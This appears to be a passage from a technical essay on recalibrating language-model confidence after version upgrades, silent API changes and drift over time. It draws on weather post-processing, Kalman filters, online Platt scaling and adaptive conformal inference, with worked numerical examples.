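The service's own regression method, ModelMIX, combines two remedies. It uses a version flag and also counts each case from the new model twice.

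### Old questions for a new language model

Asking a new language model archived questions is the equivalent of a reforecast, and it is cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 100 multiple-choice questions every hour for a year would cost $332, or about four cents a round. Answers that involve long reasoning cost much more, but even at a hundred times the price per question, 1,000 questions would cost about $40.

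Grading a new language model's answers may take more work than collecting them. A rain gauge reading stays valid whichever model made the forecast, but grades given to the old language model's answers do not apply to the new one's. A program can grade multiple-choice answers from a key, but a person or another model has to check the new free-text answers. Forecasts of events avoid this work because the outcome does not depend on the model.

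The greater difficulty is contamination, where the new model's training data include the archived questions or their answers. Suppose a new model has seen the answers to 20% of the archived questions and gets all of those right. It gets 60% of the others right, and it states 90% confidence in every answer. Its success rate on the archive is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. A recalibration map fitted to the archive therefore turns 90% into 68%, but only 60% of the model's answers to new questions are right, and a larger archive with the same share of contaminated questions would not fix the error.

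In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found signs that the problem can grow between versions. They tested whether language models recognised a fixed set of research proposals from conference submissions since 2022. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 recognised 29%, against 12% for Qwen 3.5. This shows some earlier exposure or an ability to reconstruct the title, but does not prove that the proposals were in the training data. When the titles were masked, Qwen 3.6's rate fell to 3%. Google's Gemma 3 reported recognising 36% of the proposals but could not substantiate it, so asking a model whether it has seen a text is not a reliable test.

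Past events are fair forecasting questions only if they happened after the new model's training data end. If an archive has 2,000 questions spread evenly over four years and the new model's data ended six months ago, only about 250 are usable. If the model can search the web, its searches can also reveal outcomes, as they did in tests of the AIA Forecaster. Weather models that learn from historical data have a similar problem when their reforecasts cover years they were trained on.

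Private questions reduce the risk of contamination, although they may leak after repeated use. A small set of newly written questions of similar difficulty can reveal contamination, because a contaminated model will do worse on them than on the archive.

### What changes between versions

Few researchers have measured how the calibration of stated confidence changes from one version of a language model to the next. On ConfidenceBench, Anthropic's Opus models improved with each version, but Google's Flash-Lite got worse. Related measures do not improve steadily either. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared survey answers simulated by three successive Llama models with those of real people. It looked at just 14 pairs of survey measures. The relationship between the two measures had the same direction in the simulated and real answers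 for 13 pairs with each of the two older models, but for only 10 with the newest.

Zhang and Yang studied language models that grade research proposals. The grades are scores, not probabilities, but the changes Zhang and Yang found would also affect a correction map.

| Upgrade | What changed | Consequence for a correction map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation | Refitting the level removes most of the fault |
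| Gemma 3 to 4 | Scores fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones | The old map's slope no longer fits |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | No map can separate good proposals from bad |

Mistral's newer model still wrote different comments on each proposal and could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. Its scores for proposals became somewhat more varied when Zhang and Yang reworded the request. An upgrade can therefore ruin a signal for one task and wording while leaving others intact.

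Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 requests before anyone relies on a new version of a model. If only the level of the scores has moved, they would recalibrate. If the ranking has changed, they would rescore everything, and if most scores have become the same, they would not use the new version. In a test of this procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded more strictly than GPT-5.4, and for 33% of the proposals the two disagreed on whether the proposal passed a fixed threshold. Recalibration with 48 proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%. Such an upgrade affects any track record in which a language model grades the answers, because a stricter judge makes an unchanged model look less accurate.

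A new model can also get questions wrong that the old one got right, and its confidence only partly predicts which ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that the new model's confidence identified these questions with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.81 on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks.

Smaller changes to a model do less harm. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved a learned confidence estimator between different stages of one model's training. The estimator's ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.12, and its AUROC was at least 0.87. It transferred less consistently to models trained with a different method to reason about their own confidence.

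### Carrying a correction to another model

A switch to another company's model is a more severe test. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted corrections to the token probabilities of one model's answers and applied them to another's. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on school mathematics problems and on a harder version of them. These are the ECEs, calculated here from the published changes:

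| Questions | Fitted to | Used on | No correction | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Llama | Qwen | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Ordinary | Qwen | Llama | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Hard | Llama | Qwen | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Hard | Qwen | Llama | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

The worst ECE, 0.824, equals Llama's accuracy on the ordinary problems, as it would if a model gave almost every answer a confidence near zero. The difference in fitted temperatures may explain this, since Qwen needed 3.90 on these problems and Llama only 1.82. If the temperature acts on the model's whole vocabulary, as it seems to here, too high a value spreads the probability over thousands of tokens and leaves very little for the answer. On the hard problems, Llama was right only 35% of the time, so confidences that were far too low still looked like an improvement.

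A correction trained on answers from several models transfers better to a new one. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate whether an answer is right from the question, the answer and, optionally, the name of the model that gave it. They used about 32,000 graded answers from seven language models. On new questions answered by the same seven, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.862. On thirteen other models, including some released after the training, the average was 0.814.

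The confidence scores were poorly calibrated on four of the unfamiliar models, with an average ECE of 0.259. Platt scaling fitted to 100 graded answers from each of these models lowered the ECE to 0.076, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.058. The ranking of answers did carry over to these models. The AUROC was about 0.81, so the corrected probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A user could therefore rely on old records to judge which answers tend to be wrong, and use a small number of new grades to recalibrate the probabilities.

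Hayes and colleagues included the model's name in the input, where it works like a version flag, but it helped only slightly and they had to leave it out for unfamiliar models. Adding answers from older and weaker models to the training data helped more. Average AUROC on eleven unfamiliar models was 0.649 after training on four strong models and 0.814 after three weaker ones were added. Some of that gain may come from having more data.

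### How long to keep the old grades

A Platt map can include a version flag in the same way as Murphy's map for event forecasts included offsets for different sources of questions:

L(g) = a·L(p) + b + δᵥ

Each version v has its own offset δᵥ, with the same penalty on large offsets. This works well if an upgrade mainly changes the level of confidence. If the upgrade also changes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the new version needs its own slope.

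The best weight for the old grades depends on the size of the change. Take one confidence level, and suppose a large old record gives a success rate that differs from the new version's true rate q by d. With n new grades, the observed new rate has a sampling variance of q(1 − q)/n. A blend that puts weight w on the new rate has an expected squared error of

w²·q(1 − q)/n + (1 − w)²·d²

which is lowest at

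w = d² / (d² + q(1 − q)/n)

If q is 80% and the upgrade changed the rate by 5 percentage points, the best weight on the new rate is 44% with 50 new grades and 82% with 300. Canada's weighting scheme follows the same logic. If only one of the two rates can be used, the new one is better on average after 16 grades when the change is 10 points, but only after about 178 when it is 3 points. The size of the change, d, isn't known in advance, but the effects of earlier upgrades give a rough estimate.

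These calculations also suggest how far the German results apply. A Platt map has only two numbers to fit, like a simple regression, so after a large change a few hundred new grades may be enough to refit it without the old ones. A learned correction such as Pinocchio has far more numbers to fit and, like the neural networks for wind gusts, benefits from the records of many models.

### Changes without notice

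All these remedies require knowing that the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the team flagged only shifts far larger than usual.

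They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models, which anyone can download but many customers use through a hosting company. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

This monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it needs token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get these from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts whose replies shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, then keeps sending those prompts.

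Neither method measures calibration. A detected change could be a new model or different hardware, and its effect on confidence could be large or negligible. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun part of the question archive and grade the answers. If each entry in the track record includes the date and model version, the user can also separate answers given before the change from those given after.

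## When conditions change over time

A correction can also stop fitting when both the model and the kind of question stay the same. This can happen in a regime change, when the relation between a model's output and its errors shifts over time. A weather model's temperature forecasts may be too cold in winter and about right in summer. A language model trained on text up to a certain date gives increasingly outdated answers about who holds public office, yet may still state 95% confidence in them.

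### Short and long windows

The simplest way to follow such changes is to refit the correction every day to the most recent cases, a method called a sliding window. A shorter window adapts faster, but chance affects its estimates more because they rest on fewer cases.

Suppose a model's bias changes by d per day, its random errors have variance σ², and the window holds one case for each of the last n days. The average case is about n/2 days old, so the estimated bias has an expected squared error of about

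σ²/n + (nd/2)²

which is lowest at

n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3)

If the bias drifts by 0.02 °C a day and the random errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the best window is 27 days. For a language model, suppose someone grades ten answers a day at one confidence level, about 70% of them are right, and that rate falls by one percentage point a month. The best window is then 72 days, or about 720 answers. With only one grade a day, the best window is 156 days, and the typical error rises from 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

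Meteorologists choose training windows by the same logic. Forecast errors grow with range, and *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) uses windows of 40 days for forecasts one day ahead, 60 for two days, 100 for five and 200 for ten. Rain forecasts need longer windows. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that about 720 days worked best for ensemble MOS at all the stations it studied. The benefit of using only days from the same season did not make up for the smaller sample.

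### Remembering earlier years

Because seasons recur, forecasters can also use data from previous Marches to correct this March's forecasts. In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) compared four ways of fitting ensemble MOS to ECMWF temperature forecasts at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland.

| Scheme | Data for each fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The last 40 days | The reference |
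| Regularised window | The last 40 days, but the coefficients move only one step a day | Slightly better in lowlands, worse in the mountains |
| Window plus earlier years | The last 40 days, and 81 days around the same date in earlier years | About 3–5% better |
| Smooth model | Four full years, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the year | About 3–5% better |

The results are for the CRPS. With the plain sliding window, the coefficients fluctuated from week to week, and at Hamburg they showed no clear seasonal pattern. The schemes that used several years of data gave much steadier coefficients. Lang and colleagues conclude that reducing this noise matters more than adapting quickly. The multi-year schemes mostly kept their advantage after the weather model was upgraded, but lost it at mountain stations in the period straight after the upgrade. *Supplement of Remember the past* (2020)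 repeats the test for daily rainfall with an 80-day window, and the multi-year schemes again did best.

*Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (Scheuerer, 2013) introduced the regularised window. Each day the computer starts from the previous day's coefficients and takes only one step towards the new best fit, on the theory that later steps mostly fit random features of the data. This improved rain forecasts for Germany, where each fit pooled data from many rain gauges. The results of Lang and colleagues suggest that one step a day can be too slow when a single station's errors change quickly with the season.

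### Regimes that the forecast reveals

Some changes depend on the weather instead of the calendar, and the forecast shows which kind of weather is coming. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, 2018) uses two distributions for the day's maximum wind speed at 228 German stations. If the ensemble median is below 7.5 metres per second, the forecast is a normal distribution cut off at zero. Otherwise it is a generalised extreme value distribution, which statisticians use for maxima and which usually gives more probability to very strong winds. Each distribution is fitted only to days on its side of the threshold.

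| One day ahead | CRPS | CRPS for speeds of 12 m/s and above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.26 | 0.113 |
| Cut-off normal only | 1.05 | 0.111 |
| Extreme value only | 1.04 | 0.107 |
| Switching | 1.03 | 0.103 |

Switching between the cut-off normal and extreme value distributions improved on the cut-off normal alone by only 2% overall, but by 7% for strong winds. The advantage shrank for forecasts two and three days ahead. Switching splits the data, which leaves fewer cases for fitting each distribution, and the extreme value distribution applied to only 18% of forecasts. The method could still use a 30-day window because it pooled data from all the stations.

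The last column covers every day but counts only the part of the CRPS integral at or above 12 m/s. Scoring only the days when strong winds occurred would be improper, because a forecaster who predicted a storm every day would score well on those days. Testing a correction only on record-breaking events would be improper for the same reason.

Record-breaking weather is harder to correct for because the archive contains no earlier case. A regression slope below 1 pulls forecasts towards the archive's average. If that average is 25 °C, the slope is 0.9 and the forecasts have no overall bias, the correction turns a forecast of 41 °C into 39.4 °C. An archive whose hottest day reached 38 °C cannot show whether that reduction is right. Gradual warming is less of a problem in itself, because weather models start from current observations and so their forecasts warm too. The correction goes wrong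 only if the models' errors change.

### Updating with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter updates a correction after each observation instead of refitting it to a window. In the simplest version it tracks one number, the model's bias. Let P be the variance of the current estimate, Q the variance of the bias's daily drift, and R the variance of the random errors. Each day the filter calculates

k = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)
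new bias = old bias + k × (today's error − old bias)
new P = (1 − k)(P + Q)

Suppose the model's estimated cold bias is 2 °C, with P = 0.38, Q = 0.04 and R = 4. The model forecasts 15 °C, so the corrected forecast is 17 °C, but the thermometer shows 20 °C. The raw forecast was 5 °C too cold, 3 °C more than expected. The gain k is 0.42/4.42, or 0.095, so the estimated bias rises by 0.29 °C to 2.29 °C. The variance P returns to 0.38 for the next day's update.

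In this example, the influence of an old error falls by about 10% a day. If the bias suddenly changes, the filter removes half of the resulting error in a week and 90% in 23 days. A larger Q makes the filter adapt faster but makes its estimates noisier. No other linear method has a smaller expected squared error, provided the bias drifts at random and Q and R are correct.

Kalnay tested a filter on the American temperature forecasts described earlier, using the model's own temperature as the only predictor. After a few days, the filter's typical error settled at 3.07 °C, compared with 5.36 °C for the raw forecasts and 2.29 °C for MOS. Kalnay recommends the filter mainly for removing bias and adapting to changes, and considers regression on a long archive generally better.

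### Online Platt scaling

A Platt map can also learn from one outcome at a time. The simplest rule moves the slope and intercept a small step in the direction that would have lowered the latest log loss:

a ← a − η(g − y)·L(p)
b ← b − η(g − y)

where g is the corrected probability, y is the outcome, L(p) is the log-odds of the stated probability and η sets the step size. Start with a = 1, b = 0 and η = 0.05. A wrong answer at 90% changes the slope to 0.90 and the intercept to −0.045, so the next 90% becomes 87.4%. A right answer would have raised it to 90.3%. If nine answers in ten are right, the upward and downward steps balance.

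Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, use a faster rule that adjusts its steps to the data. They prove that on any sequence of cases, the rule's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed Platt map, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weak for short records. For maps of moderate size, one version of the bound limits the average excess to 0.33 per case after 1,000 cases and 0.04 after 10,000. For comparison, always saying 50% gives a log loss of 0.69 per case. The best fixed map may also be a poor standard if conditions have changed a lot.

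In one of Gupta and Ramdas's simulations, the data drifted until the original model's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and online Platt scaling reversed them by making its map's slope negative. They also created drift in four real datasets, for example by sorting a bank's customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than a fixed map. Refitting an ordinary Platt map to all the data every few hundred cases worked almost as well on the real data, but much worse in some simulations.

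A further step, called tracking, applies histogram binning to the corrected probabilities and updates each bin's success rate after every outcome. Tracking improved calibration in most tests.

### Adaptive conformal inference

For a quantity such as temperature, a forecaster may want an interval that contains the outcome 90% of the time. Conformal inference builds one from past errors. For example, if 90% of past forecasts were within 3 °C of the observed temperature, the interval is the new forecast plus or minus 3 °C. This works if past and future cases are interchangeable, which they are not when conditions change.

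Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the percentile after each outcome. Let α be the target share of misses, here 10%, and α_t the share of past errors that today's interval leaves out. Then

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss.

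The long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of outcomes. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome cannot miss and α_t rises. If α_t goes above one, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must miss and α_t falls. α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Because α_t equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the past (α − miss) terms, that sum is also bounded, and the average of the terms goes to zero. With these settings, the share of misses is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 after 10,000.

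Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, intervals with a fixed α failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90% coverage. With a larger γ, the intervals adapt faster but their width fluctuates more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version that doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises the past errors used to compute each interval and keeps the long-run guarantee.

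The guarantee concerns only how often outcomes fall outside the intervals. A forecaster who gave an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would also achieve 90% coverage.

### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

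To stay calibrated whatever the weather does, a forecaster has to choose its forecasts at random. Suppose an opponent sees each forecast, then makes it rain if the forecast is 50% or less and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points, so no fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) attributes this result to Oakes. Now suppose instead that the opponent knows only the odds of each possible forecast, not which one the forecaster will choose.

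*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated whatever strategy an opponent uses to decide when it rains. If she knew the strategy, she could be calibrated by stating the chance of rain under it each day, rounded to a fixed list of values. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomise can do as well without knowing the opponent's strategy as she could by replying to it. The forecaster therefore has one random strategy that works against every opponent. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, or 1,000 days for 10 percentage points and 8,000 for 5.

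A later method by Foster shows how this can work. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 45% and too rarely after forecasts of 55%, by the same number of days. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two forecasts. Rain would worsen the record at 45% and improve the record at 55% by nearly the same amount, and a dry day would do the reverse. On average, the errors hardly grow, whether or not it rains.

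Calibration alone therefore doesn't prove knowledge. When Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's method on historical rain data, it ended up forecasting the average frequency of rain every day, which has no resolution. They combine the two approaches by running Foster's method separately within each bin of a model's forecasts. The model supplies the resolution, and the random choice guarantees calibration. With ten bins, the guarantee only limits calibration error to 25 points after 10,000 cases and 7 after a million, so the case for using the method in practice depends on experiments.

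### A hybrid forecast that learns from resolved questions

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) updates a correction for event forecasts in date order. Its system combines an existing forecast, such as a market price, with forecasts from four open language models made without access to it. The questions are divided into nine "regimes", which are sources, such as the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, not periods of time.

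With one language model, the combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's and λ is the fitted weight. If a market gives 70%, a model gives 55% and λ is 0.2, the result is 67%. A model that is less accurate than the market can still help if the market tends to be wrong in the direction of the model's disagreement.

For each new question, the system fits its weights only to earlier questions that had resolved by then. It fits one set of weights to all sources and another to the question's own source. The source's own set gets a share of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions from that source, so the two sets count equally at 50 questions. The system then recalibrates the result with an isotonic map, using the forecasts it would have made for past questions at the time. Until 150 questions have resolved, it repeats the existing forecast.

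These are the Brier scores on 4,974 questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Combination, same weights for all sources | 0.0743 |
| Combination, weights by source | 0.0732 |

The full system improved on the recalibrated existing forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. Its last step, recalibration, accounted for about a quarter of that gain. The gain was clear on Manifold but close to zero on Polymarket. The language models got less weight in markets and crowds with more participants, perhaps because the forecasts from these larger groups already contained most of what the models could add.

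On 1,173 later questions, from February 2026 onwards, the gain was similar (0.0023), but its interval included zero. The language models also made their forecasts after the events, although Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended. Old and new questions count equally towards the weights, so each new outcome changes the weights less as the record grows. The system would therefore adjust slowly if a once reliable source became worse.

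### Outcomes that arrive late

All these methods learn only from known outcomes. A forecast for tomorrow can be checked in a day, but a forecast about next year's election can't be checked until the election is over. If a model's success rate falls by one percentage point a month and outcomes take six months, the correction will be off by six points even before any lag from the window, and adding more questions won't reduce that error. The guarantees for online Platt scaling and adaptive conformal inference also assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast.

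Delay also distorts the record, because some outcomes arrive earlier than others. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, and each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the months. By the end of June, about 15 questions have resolved "yes" and the other 85 are still open. A correction fitted to the resolved questions would be based only on events that happened. Using only resolved questions keeps future information out of the correction but does not remove this bias. A safer rule is to add each question to the record only after its deadline, even if it resolved early.

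Questions that close within a week give quicker feedback, but a correction fitted to them may not work for questions that stay open for a year.

### Detecting a stale correction

A correction has gone stale when its recent errors are larger than chance would explain. For a recent batch of cases with corrected probabilities g and outcomes y, calculate

z = Σ(y − g) / √(Σ g(1 − g))

If the correction still fits and the cases are independent, z is between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. Suppose 200 recent answers had a corrected confidence of 80%. About 160 should be right, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If only 145 are right, z is −2.7.

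Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Someone who tests a new batch every week and reacts whenever z is above 2 or below −2 will get two or three false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 3 cuts that to about one every seven years, but real changes then take longer to detect. With that limit, a batch needs about 580 answers to have an even chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, and about 140 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 70%.

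The sum can also hide errors that cancel, such as overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 60%. Fitting a new Platt map to the recent corrected probabilities can reveal these errors, because the map's slope should be close to 1 and its intercept close to 0 if the correction still works. For intervals, Gibbs and Candès plot the share of outcomes covered over 500 trading days. With a 90% target, chance alone moves that share by up to about 2.7 points in either direction.

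After an alarm, asking the model a sample of archived questions again can narrow down the cause. If its answers and stated confidences are the same as before, the model has probably not changed, and the cause is more likely to be a change in the questions, the grading or the facts.
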